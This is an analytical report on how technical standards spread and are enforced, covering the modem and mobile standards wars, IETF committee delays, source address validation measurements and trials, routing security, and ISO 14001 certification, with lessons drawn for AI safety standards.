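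Before 1997, the fastest modem for an ordinary telephone line ran at about 33 kilobits per second (33K). Rockwell Semiconductor dominated the market for modem chips and licensed its technology to resellers, the largest of which was US Robotics. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) describes how the growth of the web created demand for faster modems, and US Robotics developed its own 56K design, called X2. Rockwell, Motorola and Lucent backed a rival design called K56Flex. Each camp held patents on its own design, and US Robotics had a chance to stop depending on Rockwell's technology.

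Both designs reached the market in early 1997, and within six months they were similar in quality and price. If a customer's modem used one design and the internet provider's equipment used the other, the connection fell back to the old speed. A 56K modem cost about $200, roughly twice the price of a 33K one, so a customer who guessed wrong wasted about $100.

Standard theory suggests that each town should have tipped towards one design. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2004), in *Coordination vs. Differentiation in a Standards War*, tested this with data on 2,233 internet providers. Customers nearly always dialled a local number, so the country's roughly 2,300 calling areas formed separate or partly overlapping markets. Providers that had upgraded were split between X2 and Flex more evenly than if each had chosen independently at random. A provider was less likely to adopt a design the more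 of its competitors had adopted it. This result is weaker in the model that allows competitors to react to one another, but it is still evidence against tipping. Presumably a provider surrounded by X2 rivals could hope to win all the local customers who had bought Flex.

By October 1997 just over half of the providers had upgraded, but none of the biggest had, and neither design was clearly ahead. Sales were well below what both camps had hoped.

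The ITU had meanwhile been working on a common standard. In February 1998 it announced a consensus on V.90, which combined technology from both designs. It had expected the work to take two years and finished well ahead of that, a record for the organisation. Owners of either type of modem could update its software to work with a provider's V.90 equipment. Sales were strong after the ITU approved the standard in September.

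US Robotics accepted the compromise even though X2 appeared to be ahead in the market. In *Coordination costs and standard setting*, Greenstein and Rysman (2009) argue that it is misleading here to picture a typical standards war, in which fixed designs compete until one wins or a public-spirited body steps in. According to Simcoe and Watson's summary of their explanation, both camps expected to end up with an ITU standard, and US Robotics never believed the market would tip to X2. Its lead was useful for bargaining. Once Rockwell and the others agreed to put a substantial amount of US Robotics' intellectual property into V.90, US Robotics gained more from faster sales than it lost by giving up X2.

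Both camps accepted the V.90 compromise because they were losing sales without compatibility, and nobody had to police the standard afterwards. But the gain came from compatibility between customers and their providers. Competing providers had some reason to stay different from each other, and the market didn't settle on a common standard until a committee offered one.

### CDMA against TDMA

As mobile operators replaced analogue networks with digital ones in the 1990s, they had two main ways to fit many calls into the same radio spectrum. Time-division multiple access (TDMA) gives each call its own brief, recurring slot on a frequency. Code-division multiple access (CDMA) sends many calls over the same frequencies at once and marks each with a code that lets the receiver pick it out.

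European governments and operators wanted one system for the whole continent and backed GSM, which uses TDMA. The United States let operators choose their own system. Qualcomm, the American company that developed CDMA for mobile phones, promised operators that it would carry more calls on the same spectrum, and would earn royalties on its patents if they adopted it.

The contest ended in what Farrell and Simcoe call a "duopoly stalemate", with each technology holding a significant share of the world market. Simcoe and Watson note that American mobile phones did not work in Europe for many years. Lamanauskas, of the ITU, is right that the industry eventually converged, but it did so when operators on both sides moved to a later generation of technology.

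A stalemate was possible because the gain from sharing a standard was smaller than it looked. CDMA customers could always call GSM customers because the telephone network converted calls between the two systems. Customers lost roaming and some choice of handset, but they still had a useful phone. Farrell and Simcoe count this as an advantage of leaving the choice to the market, because a drawn contest can show that network effects were weak all along.

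### Measuring how commercial stakes slow a committee

OSI's history suggests that committees slow down when their members have money at stake. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured this effect at the IETF, whose drafts and mailing lists are public. Researchers from universities and government made up much of the early IETF, but the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001.

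Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. Those that became proposed standards took an average of 774 days, a little over two years, from first submission to last revision.

The more commercial groups may have had harder technical problems than the less commercial ones, so Simcoe used a second kind of IETF document as a control. These informational and experimental papers come from the same working groups as the standards and go through the same publication process. But the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to comply with them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. A technically difficult subject should slow both kinds of document, so delay that appears only in the standards is more likely to come from conflict over who benefits.

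Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of email domains on each group's mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days (standard error 1.9) to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard.

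The estimate varies with the method:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against unendorsed documents | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Same, using only closely matched documents | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Same, within a single working group | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Correcting for drafts that switch category during review | 12.3 | 5.9 |
| Standards alone, with no control documents | 4.2 | 1.5 |

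The effect was larger for the protocols closest to users' applications, where firms were releasing new products, than for the older protocols underneath. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to the control documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they cannot offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. This difference is not statistically significant when the comparison is limited to documents from the same working group.

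Commercial participants were not assigned to groups at random. Firms may have sent more people where a standard mattered more, and engineers may have checked an important standard more carefully than an informational paper. The control documents cannot rule this out. Simcoe also does not conclude that the delay did harm. Earlier drafts of the study found that standards that took longer also attracted more citations, perhaps because they were better or because they were more important to begin with.

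Simcoe studied bargaining over compatibility standards partly because these standards are self-enforcing, so cheating afterwards does not complicate the analysis. Simcoe suggests that the findings about conflict could extend to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but adds that conflict there might show up as poor compliance, or as firms shopping for a friendlier standards body. A safety committee may therefore agree quickly because its members have settled their differences, or because they have noticed that nobody will check whether they comply.

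### The lessons for AI, and who draws them

Cihon's 2019 report gave the clearest early advice to AI developers. Leading AI laboratories were largely absent from the work on AI standards at ISO and the IEEE, and Cihon urged them to join before the important choices were made. The advice assumes that being early is an advantage, and the telecom and internet contests offer ready examples. US Robotics turned an early lead in adoption into a share of the V.90 modem standard, and TCP/IP had users while OSI was still a set of drafts. But these were leads in the market, whereas Cihon's advice was to join the standards committees early. OSI's founders did that, and they spent much of the next two decades in committee work.

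Cihon also urged laboratories to build up their own expertise in standards, and the idea of sending more experts appeals to governments that treat AI standardisation as a contest between states. The consensus rule makes the idea plausible, because it gives influence to whoever attends and lets a determined minority cause delay. IBM's delegates showed how skilled participants can use that rule. A company's experts on a telecoms committee usually try to get its technology into the standard, but on an AI safety committee they may have more to gain from keeping a costly requirement out. Sending more experts would then bring in more people with a reason to weaken the standard, as well as more knowledge.

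The histories give mixed support to another lesson, that the first or dominant standard will win and so a country or company should try to own it. This lesson comes from the theory of tipping and underlies the view that the protocols connecting AI agents are a strategic prize. TCP/IP fits the prediction if "first" means first in use, but OSI lost, which contradicts the prediction if "dominant" means having the most powerful backers. Neither modem design won outright, and mobile telephony supported two standards for years.

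Nokia's article on AI regulation treats fragmentation as the main danger and uses incompatible electrical plugs as a warning. Chin and colleagues propose their "third way" in response to the same worry. The modem war best supports this worry, since sales stayed well below both camps' hopes until the ITU offered a common standard. Fragmentation did much less harm in mobile telephony.

The reason parties don't share a standard also matters. Simcoe and Watson use "fragmentation" only for cases where everyone wants a common standard but they cannot agree on which one. They call it "forking" when at least one party prefers to be incompatible, and point out that a fork can be efficient if variety is worth more than compatibility. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous a model may be are closer to forking. A better negotiating forum will not necessarily lead them to agree, and a single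 standard might be the laxer one.

Internet engineers tend to stress a different lesson, that a design should be tested in use before it becomes a standard. Landweber gives continuous testing as a main reason for the internet's success. The IETF made such testing part of its rules. In the period Simcoe studied, a proposed standard could advance to the next stage only after it had multiple independent implementations. For AI, this would mean trying out a testing procedure on real models in several laboratories before a committee fixes it. But the lesson depends on interoperability being simple to test, by checking whether two machines can exchange data. Two laboratories could run the same test for dangerous capabilities, get the same score and both miss the danger.

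The broadest lesson drawn for AI is to trust voluntary consensus. Nokia's article presents telecoms as the model for AI, and Lamanauskas is reassured that rival mobile standards converged. Their confidence rests on firms having followed TCP/IP and V.90 without inspectors. But these histories were less voluntary than that suggests, because public money funded the development of the internet protocols and ARPA forced its own contractors to use them.

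The domain name system is a good example for sceptics. A commentary published on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, objects that rough consensus did not solve the abuse of that system. Criminals register names to run fraudulent sites and control malicious software. The company that sells a name collects its fee whoever the buyer is, and most of the victims are not its customers. Engineers could agree on how computers should look up a name because everyone gains when lookups work, but that agreement gave sellers no reason to turn criminals away.

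Voluntary consensus can fail even for interoperability. In the late 1990s AOL had the largest instant messaging network and blocked rivals that tried to connect to it. Working groups at the IETF wrote open messaging protocols, but AOL still had an interest in keeping its users to itself. Simcoe and Watson credit outside events with ending the dispute. In 2001 the US Federal Communications Commission approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that AOL give rivals access before offering advanced messaging services, and users later switched to text messages and social networks.

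### What case histories cannot show

Histories of standards contests leave out the standards that were set without one. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a typical laptop uses between 250 and 500 compatibility standards, and few of these were the subject of a famous standards war. Researchers who looked at 250 such standards attributed 44 per cent to industry consortia, 36 per cent to accredited standards bodies and 20 per cent to individual companies. Farrell and Simcoe think economists have paid more attention to standards wars and dominant firms than to committees and converters, and they question whether the most studied routes are the most common or merely the most interesting. Anyone who learns about standards from the histories of OSI and 56K modems will probably overestimate how often firms fight over them.

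A single history also has no control group. TCP/IP was free, tested, well funded and early, so its one victory over OSI doesn't show which of these advantages it needed. Economists still argue about whether markets settle on inferior technologies, and the QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. Farrell and Simcoe explain that settling the question would take something like a random early lead for one of two technologies that clearly differ in quality, and such natural experiments are hard to find. The studies by Simcoe and by Augereau and colleagues provide better evidence than most because each makes many comparisons within one case, between documents or between local markets.

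The historical record is open to dispute. Russell's first article on OSI, in 2006, used it mainly as a foil for the internet, as the internet's own engineers did. OSI veterans wrote in to complain, and after interviewing them Russell published a different account. It describes a "palace revolt" in 1992, when internet engineers turned on leaders who had recommended considering some OSI technology. Crocker, who held a post in the IETF's leadership at the time, calls this a "gross mischaracterization" in *OSI* (2013) and says the engineers objected to leaders choosing before the community had finished its evaluation. Policy writers should be careful about drawing a lesson from the revolt when people who were in the organisation cannot agree whether it was about technology or procedure.

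For AI safety, the most serious gap in these histories is that all three contests were over interoperability standards. The firms disagreed about which design to use and how much compatibility was worth, but a firm that adopted the common standard benefited from doing so. The histories contain no case of a firm that would do better by quietly ignoring the standard, which is the position of a developer deciding whether to skip an expensive safety test. The internet does have practices that a network may do better by ignoring, such as source address validation, and researchers can count the networks that follow them.

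## Measurements and a randomised trial of internet security standards

Every internet packet carries its sender's address as well as its recipient's. Routers need only the recipient's address to deliver it, and nothing in the internet's basic design makes them check the sender's. Anyone who controls a computer can therefore send packets under a false address, which engineers call spoofing. Since 2000, internet engineers have recommended, in a document called BCP 38, that networks drop such packets before they leave. This practice is called source address validation, and the incentives to adopt it resemble those for a safety standard. Researchers have measured which networks do it and have run an experiment to test what would persuade the rest.

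### How a false address becomes an attack

Suppose an attacker wants to take a hospital's website offline. The attacker's computer sends a short question to a public server, such as one that looks up domain names, and gives the hospital's address as the sender's. The server then sends the hospital a reply much longer than the question, which amplifies the attack. By using thousands of servers at once, the attacker can fill the hospital's connection with these replies. The hospital can see which servers sent the replies, but not who sent the questions. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of GitHub, a site that hosts software, which faced attacks of 1.35 terabits per second in 2018.

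A filter at the edge of the attacker's network would stop this attack at the first step. If that network holds the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, its router lets out a packet from 192.0.2.17 but drops one that gives the hospital's address as its source, which cannot be genuine. Operators can keep a list of permitted addresses by hand, or have the router check whether it would send a reply to the source address over the link the packet arrived on.

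Filtering takes engineers' time to set up and to maintain as customers and addresses change. A mistake can cut off paying customers, especially those who connect through two providers and split their traffic between them. The operator gains almost nothing, since its own network is as exposed as before to attacks from networks that don't filter. The operators of more than 60,000 networks therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as the five developers.

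A commentary on CircleID (2014) disputed this account, arguing that spoofing is not a tragedy of the commons given what operators gain and lose, since bandwidth costs money and new tools were making filters easier to apply. Dropping false packets does save an operator bandwidth, but probably very little. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which most operators said that spoofed packets made up only a small fraction of their traffic.

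### One open network is enough

In the five-firm game, each firm that adopted the standard added the same amount of safety. Spoofing is different because an attacker can rent a computer in any network that doesn't filter and use it to reach every amplifying server on the internet. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. Partial adoption still helps a little by leaving attackers fewer networks to use. But Lone and colleagues see no way to get the remaining operators to filter, because no regulation or fine forces them to.

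In a small group, depending on the weakest link can make cooperation easier. Suppose a precaution costs each of five firms 4, and each gains 5 if all of them take it but nothing if even one does not. Once four have adopted it, the fifth nets 1 by joining and 0 by staying out, so full adoption is stable. This works only if every member gains more than it pays. Among 60,000 networks, some will always have nothing to gain, so the others know they can't count on full adoption.

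Outsiders also can't easily tell which networks filter, because testing a network requires sending a false packet from inside it. Customers and other operators therefore rarely know whether a provider complies, so compliance doesn't affect its reputation.

Researchers have found two ways around this. Luckie's team runs the Spoofer project, in which volunteers install a program that sends test packets with false addresses to the project's servers. If a packet arrives, the volunteer's network did not filter it. By August 2019 the project had tested 6,938 networks, about a tenth of those on the internet.

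The second method uses faulty home routers and needs no volunteers. The researchers send one of these routers a request to look up a domain name. The router forwards the request to a lookup server elsewhere but leaves the researchers' address on it as the sender's, which is false for a packet leaving that home network. If the network doesn't filter out packets with false sender addresses, the lookup server receives the request and answers the researchers directly. An answer from an address they never contacted therefore shows that the network lacks this filter.

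In the year to August 2019, 25.2 per cent of the roughly 2,800 networks that volunteers tested let out packets with false source addresses from at least part of their address space. Luckie and colleagues found no measurable improvement over the previous decade. Technical difficulty explains little of this. For 438 of the tested networks, the upstream provider could have switched on an automatic check without blocking any legitimate traffic, yet 21.5 per cent of those networks also let out such packets.

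Networks do not always adopt security measures, even when they would benefit directly. Filtering out incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal protects the network that does it, but about two-thirds of tested networks did not do so fully.

### Which providers have the largest gaps

Lone and colleagues looked for the causes. They combined both kinds of test over six months of 2019 to study 334 internet providers in 61 countries, and found gaps in filtering at 250 of them. (They also give the total as 343, which fits their headline figure of 73 per cent.) They then estimated how much of each provider's address space lacked filtering. If one address in a block of 256 could send false packets, they counted the whole block and nothing beyond it, which probably understates the problem. The median estimate was just 0.12 per cent of a provider's address space.

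They had 12 indicators of what might explain the differences, covering network complexity, the company's security efforts, its size and finances, and its country and industry commitments. Their preferred regression used nine of these and accounted for just under half of the variation (adjusted R-squared 0.47).

| Factor | Associated difference in the share of address space with gaps |
|---|---|
| Provider signs at least one of its routes | About 27% less |
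| Twice as many amplifying servers in the network | About 29% more |
| One more point on the ITU's ten-point index of a country's digital development | About 15% less |
| More computers infected with spam software | No significant difference |
| Higher revenue or subscription price (in a smaller sample) | No significant difference |

Signing a route means publishing a cryptographic record of which network may announce a block of addresses. The paper gives the difference for signing as 31.3 per cent, but that misreads the coefficient of −0.313, which is on a logarithmic scale. Since e to the power −0.313 is 0.73, the correct figure is about 27 per cent. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant in the smaller sample with financial data.

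Neither signing routes nor shutting down amplifying servers blocks false packets by itself. The most likely explanation is that some companies put more effort into security in general, including security that mostly helps others. The study cannot show why they do.

Lone and colleagues are inconsistent about size. In their regression, among companies that hold over 450,000 addresses (about three-quarters of the sample), those with more subscribers have larger gaps. Yet they write in their policy discussion that smaller providers do worse on average. Large size does not prevent full filtering, since Luckie's team found that Comcast and AT&T, two of the largest and most complex networks, filter throughout.

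The regression covers only the 250 providers with an observed gap. It can help explain why some providers have bigger gaps than others, but not why some have no gap, which is what the designer of a safety standard would most want to know.

### Does telling operators help?

Between 2016 and December 2018, Luckie and colleagues also sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks had failed the test, to try to get them to fix the problem. They sent the emails in bursts, but repairs did not spike afterwards, and the rate of repair did not fall when the emails stopped.

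Publicity looked more promising. In April 2018 the team began posting monthly lists of networks with gaps to regional mailing lists for network engineers. Repairs rose from 10.6 a month to 21.5. Between the year before the postings and the year after, the share of networks with gaps that fixed them rose by about half in both the United States (from 16 to 24 per cent) and Brazil (from 21 to 31 per cent).

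But volunteers were also running more tests, which reveals more repairs, as Luckie and colleagues acknowledge in the slides they presented with the paper. A national training programme also began in Brazil around the same time. The team had no comparison group of networks that it left alone, so it couldn't tell how many networks would have made the repair anyway.

In *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022) used the faulty-router method to identify 2,320 operators in 118 countries whose networks let out packets with false source addresses. They randomly divided the operators into a control group, which received no message, and groups that each received one of eight treatments. Three treatments were direct emails with different wording. Three more used the same wordings but went to the country's computer emergency response team, with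 a request to pass them on. One was a posting to a public mailing list. In the last, NIC.br, an internet body that Brazilian operators trust, sent the messages in Portuguese.

The plain wording described the problem and how to fix it. A second version added that 75 per cent of the world's operators already filter. In a third, the team pointed out that the recipient suffers fewer attacks because other networks filter, and asked it to return the favour. The team sent the messages in October 2020, repeated them in December to operators that had not acted, and checked every week until the end of February 2021.

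| Message | Operators | Apparently fixed | Share | Ratio to control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 345 | 112 | 32.5% | – |
| Plain | 637 | 206 | 32.3% | 0.99 (0.82–1.20) |
| Return the favour | 539 | 175 | 32.5% | 1.00 (0.82–1.22) |
| Most others already filter | 472 | 150 | 31.8% | 0.97 (0.80–1.19) |

Neither the wording of the emails nor the use of a trusted Brazilian sender made a difference. Almost a third of the operators that received no email also appeared to fix the problem, so without a control group the researchers might well have attributed hundreds of repairs to their emails.

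Some of those repairs were probably not real, because a gap also disappears from the data if somebody unplugs the faulty router that revealed it. This affects every group equally, but it makes a real effect harder to see. If three-quarters of the apparent repairs were only routers going offline, an email that increased genuine repairs by half would raise the total by an eighth, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial therefore rules out a large effect from private messages more firmly than a modest one.

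The table leaves out the public mailing lists, whose effect is harder to dismiss. Brazilian operators named on a list fixed their networks faster than the control group, by a margin that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Lone and colleagues discount this result because they tested so many treatments that one could easily reach significance by chance. Another group was significantly slower than its controls, and nobody would conclude from this that the message did harm. When they pooled all the countries, operators named on lists made repairs at about 1.26 times the control group's rate, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.62, which is compatible with both no effect and the 50% increase in Luckie's data. Outside Brazil, the team had to assign whole countries to this treatment, which makes the comparison less reliable, so whether publicity works remains an open question.

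### Why operators did nothing

The team then surveyed the operators. Only 32 replied, less than 2 per cent, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that ignorance of the problem was not the main obstacle. Ninety per cent already knew that their network lacked filtering, and two-thirds said they were the person responsible for it. When asked why they had not acted, 30 per cent said they lacked the technical knowledge, another 30 per cent said they lacked time, and 18 per cent cited fear of downtime or slower service. About 42 per cent planned to filter in future.

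"Lack of time" presumably means that other work came first. One provider replied, acknowledging the problem and saying it would return to it after signing its routes, another security project.

Messages can work when the recipient has something at stake. Luckie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers warned organisations about weaknesses in their own systems. After the warning, 11 per cent more of them took action than in the control group, though most still did nothing.

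Pledges have a poor record too. In 2014 the non-profit Internet Society launched Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), whose members pledge to follow good practice. By August 2019 it had 205 member organisations, and 159 of them said they filtered packets with false addresses. Luckie's team found that 25 per cent of the members' networks that visitors had probably tested let such packets out, compared with 22 per cent of networks in general. The figure was 11 per cent in tests that members had probably run themselves, but members have an obvious reason to test the parts of their networks they have just fixed.

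Lone and colleagues are more hopeful about the pledge, because only 16 of the 250 providers they found with gaps had signed it. But that figure is little evidence for the pledge unless we also know how many of the other providers had signed.

Mild official encouragement did no better. From 2014 to 2016 the US National Science Foundation asked universities to address spoofing when they applied for network grants, and suggested that they run the Spoofer test. Of 22 winners, only four ran it while applications were open, and three later showed gaps, while none of the ten universities in a comparison group did. Luckie's team also heard that the filter was dropped from a US purchasing standard for cloud services late in the drafting, after cloud companies called it "too hard to implement". This is only an anecdote, but many such companies also sell protection against the attacks.

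### Security standards that help the adopter

Two other internet security standards, DNSSEC and RPKI, benefit their adopters more. DNSSEC adds cryptographic signatures to the domain name system, so that a computer looking up a bank's address can detect a forged answer. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver to, and have traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them, so one network can attract another's traffic by mistake or on purpose. With RPKI, networks sign their routes, and others can check an announcement against the signed record and reject it if the two conflict.

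Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled how such standards spread. Let x be the share of users who have adopted, c the cost of adopting and B(x) the benefit to an adopter. A user adopts once B(x) exceeds c. In their preferred version, each newcomer adds less than the one before:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the benefit when everyone has adopted.

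If M is 3 and adopting costs 1, the benefit exceeds the cost once 9 per cent of users have adopted, and the rest then follow without further help. If adopting costs 2, this tipping point is 33 per cent. Below it, adoption stalls, as it did with IPv6. A government can get past the tipping point by requiring some users to adopt, or lower it by subsidising the software. Designers can bundle the standard with something early adopters want. They can also make it useful inside a single organisation, as happened with SSH, a secure way of logging in to a remote computer.

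DNSSEC fits the model well. A domain owner gains from signing the domain's records only if users' software checks the signatures, and users gain from checking only if owners sign. Ozment and Schechter compare this to video recorders and rental shops. The registries that run endings such as ".com" had less reason to take part, because full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth they needed. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected that US purchasing rules, subsidised software and bundling would eventually be enough to get those who would benefit from DNSSEC to adopt it, but they did not know how long it would take.

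Source address validation has no tipping point in this model, because a network benefits from other networks' filtering whether or not it filters too. Requiring a tenth of networks to filter would therefore not lead the rest to do so.

RPKI falls in between, and the signing of routes has spread faster than the checking of them. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that signed records covered a majority of the internet's IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the share of routes with a valid record at 60.3 per cent in February 2026, up about six points in a year, but only 26.6 per cent of the points from which researchers measure the internet were in networks that reject invalid routes. In Indonesia, about 90 per cent of routes were signed, but checking protected only a little over 22 per cent of measurement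 points.

APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, attributes this to operators' incentives. Signing is low-risk, has clear benefits and comes with good tools, but an operator that starts rejecting routes may drop its customers' legitimate traffic.

The 26.6 per cent probably understates the protection, because large networks carry traffic for many small ones. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet because so many major networks reject them. Signing can also spread quickly when one organisation acts for many. Between April and July 2026, the share of China's routes covered by signed records rose from 4 to 81 per cent, because the national registry published the records on behalf of the big internet providers. That was largely one institution's decision, so the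 rise is weak evidence of what thousands of Chinese network operators would have done on their own.

The deployment figures do not simply follow private benefit, however.

| Practice | Who mainly benefits | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking false addresses on outgoing packets | Other networks | About 75% of tested networks showed no gap (year to August 2019) |
| Blocking incoming packets that claim to come from inside | The network itself | About 33% of tested networks showed no gap (year to August 2019) |
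| Signing routes | The signer, where others check | 60.3% of IPv4 routes (February 2026) |
| Rejecting invalid routes | The network's customers and the signers | 26.6% of measurement points (February 2026) |

These percentages measure different things in different years, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Even so, BCP 38 looks surprisingly common, given that it has the least private benefit of these practices. One reason may be that operators have had much longer to adopt it than RPKI. Another may be that some engineers adopt it out of conscientiousness.

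Some of the filtering also came with the equipment. Luckie and colleagues often found customers who could send traffic only from their own addresses, mainly because of features built into DOCSIS, the standard for connecting cable modems to cable networks. Operators of those networks got the safety practice through an interoperability standard, without each having to choose it. Luckie's team concludes that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for manufacturers to turn filtering on by default.

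### What the networks can tell us about AI developers

The best-supported lesson for AI is that if a precaution costs a developer money and mainly protects other people, guidance documents, reminders and appeals to what everyone else is doing will probably change little on their own. Most of the operators who answered the survey already knew about the gap, and an AI developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities very likely knows that the test exists.

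MANRS is a reason to be wary of signed commitments, at least until someone independent has checked them. In both fields, checking them requires inside access. Outsiders can put questions to a released AI model, but they can't see which tests the developer ran before release or what it did about the results. Even with access, checking a model for dangers is much harder than checking whether a network lets out packets with false source addresses.

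The trial does not show that AI developers will ignore everything short of a fine. The researchers emailed thousands of engineers, many at small companies, and nobody was watching what any particular recipient did. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so governments can speak to each chief executive and journalists can report on each company by name. If publicity has any effect, which the mailing-list results leave open, it should be stronger on a famous company than on an obscure network.

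Operators' reasons for inaction may not apply to AI companies either. Many operators said they lacked expertise or time, and asked for training and simpler router settings. A leading AI company can hire the experts it needs. For such a company, the main drawback of adopting a standard is more likely to be delay while competitors move ahead, and training won't reduce that.

Harm from AI may also be easier to trace. Spoofing hides where an attack came from, which makes it hard for victims to sue a careless network or even complain about it. When an AI product causes harm, people can often find out which company made it, so lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation are more likely to work. This is less true of a model that anyone can download, alter and run privately.

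The small number of developers matters most for the weakest-link problem. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack can go to the least guarded one that is capable enough. If only five companies have such models and all five would lose from a disaster, their position may resemble the five-firm example above, in which each has a reason to keep to the precaution as long as the others do. As more developers reach the same capability, their position becomes more like the internet's, because a sixth company that would lose nothing from a disaster could undo the other five's precautions. Other risks don't have this structure. For example, a developer that secures its systems against theft makes its models harder to steal, whatever its rivals do.

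## Statistical studies of certified management processes

A signed commitment should be more credible if someone independent checks it, as certification is supposed to do. Hundreds of thousands of firms hold certificates for how they manage quality or environmental protection, so researchers can compare them with firms that have none. The comparison is relevant to AI because ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, works the same way.

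### What an auditor certifies

A management system standard is a process standard that covers how an organisation runs one side of its business. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which requires a factory to review its environmental practices, write a plan and carry it out, name the people responsible, and decide how it will correct problems. The factory may audit itself and declare that it complies, but ISO strongly encourages it to hire an outside auditor, who checks the system, issues a certificate and returns every year.

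An ISO 14001 auditor certifies that a factory has an environmental management system, not that the factory is clean. The standard sets no limit on emissions, and a factory with a poor legal record can be certified. The factory has to commit to obeying environmental law, but it does not have to show that its compliance has improved, because having the management system counts as evidence of the commitment.

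Such a certificate could still plausibly reduce pollution. Some firms break the law because they don't know what it requires or have lost track of a permit, and writing everything down should help them. Others break it deliberately, and a yearly visit from an outside auditor may discourage them. Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 works in both ways, though they have no direct evidence of either.

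ISO did not design ISO 14001 as a tool of public policy. The Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) concluded that the standard would be an excellent tool if firms implemented it conscientiously, but could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability.

### Why firms pay for a certificate

William Glasser, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official, told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spent about $1 million on average to get certified. Consumers are probably not the main reason facilities seek certification. Of three managers of certified plants Potoski and Prakash interviewed, only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Another doubted that consumers recognised it but thought suppliers and vendors did. All nine state and federal regulators they spoke to saw it as a sign of some commitment, although one said very few regulators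 would give a certified plant an "auto pass".

Business customers matter more. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) studied the spread of the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, which includes ISO 9001, across 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. It found that governments and foreign multinationals pushed firms towards certification, which also spread along trade ties between countries. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test whether European firms certified first and then asked their foreign suppliers to do the same, after which the standard spread to other firms in the suppliers' countries. The results were consistent with this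 sequence.

Trade does not fully explain why certification is more common in some countries than in others. In December 1999, 52 per cent of the 14,106 facilities with ISO 14001 certificates were in Western Europe and 36 per cent were in Asia, but only 4.5 per cent were in the United States. In an earlier article, Potoski and Prakash found such differences puzzling because leading multinationals had promoted the standard and businesses had long complained about rigid environmental rules. In the 2005 study, American facilities were no more likely to certify in states that gave audit findings legal protection, and no less likely in states with more environmental lawsuits. These results count against the common explanation that American firms feared an audit would turn up violations that a court could use against them.

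### Does customer demand create a network effect?

Suppose a certificate costs a supplier $40,000 a year, and each customer that insists on one brings in $10,000 a year in profit. The supplier should certify if more than four customers insist, regardless of how many other suppliers hold certificates. This is ordinary demand, which does not by itself create a network effect.

Certification can have a network effect if it leads more buyers to require it. A buyer with ten possible suppliers, two of them certified, loses most of its choice by requiring a certificate. If eight are certified, it loses little, so it may as well require one. More suppliers then get certified, which makes it easier for the next buyer to do the same. Certified firms may also require certification from their own suppliers, as in Corbett's account. The market could then tip towards certification, even though no product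 has to connect to any other.

A certificate also does less to set a firm apart as more of its competitors get one. Once nearly all of them have one, a firm keeps its certificate mainly to avoid losing customers.

The larger problem is that this network effect rewards suppliers for being certified, whether or not they follow the certified procedures. A certified supplier that ignores its own procedures keeps all its customers until somebody notices, and its parts fit as well as they did before. So customer demand can make certification self-enforcing without doing the same for compliance with the safety standard.

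### ISO 14001 and obeying the law

Simply comparing certified factories with uncertified ones can overstate or understate a standard's effect. If well-run factories are more likely to certify, certified factories will have better records even if certification changes nothing. If factories in trouble certify to placate regulators, a standard that works may appear to have no effect.

Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this in a study of 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, given its size, past compliance, emissions, inspection frequency, state and neighbourhood. Then they estimated how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility had spent out of compliance, allowing for unmeasured factors that might affect both certification and compliance.

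Certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points (standard error 3.4), which Potoski and Prakash round to about 25 days a year. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4 days to about 52.

Most of the effect seems to come from the correction. Potoski and Prakash write that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a gap of only four days a year. These can't both be raw averages, because the average for the whole sample was 11.4 per cent and 96 per cent of the facilities were uncertified. But if the raw gap was close to that, the estimate of 25 days depends on the inference that certified facilities would otherwise have done worse than similar uncertified ones.

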